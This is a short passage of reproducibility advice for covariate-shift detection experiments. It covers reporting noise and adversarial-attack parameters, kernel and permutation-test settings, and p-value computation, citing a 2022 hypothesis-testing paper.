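- **Shifts that others can rebuild.** The pixel scale for noise, and for adversarial images the size of the attack and the network it targeted.
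- **Test settings.** The kernel and its width, the number of shuffles, and how the software computes p-values. For example, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) specifies a KS implementation that gives exact p-values for samples of up to 10,000 and approximate ones above that.
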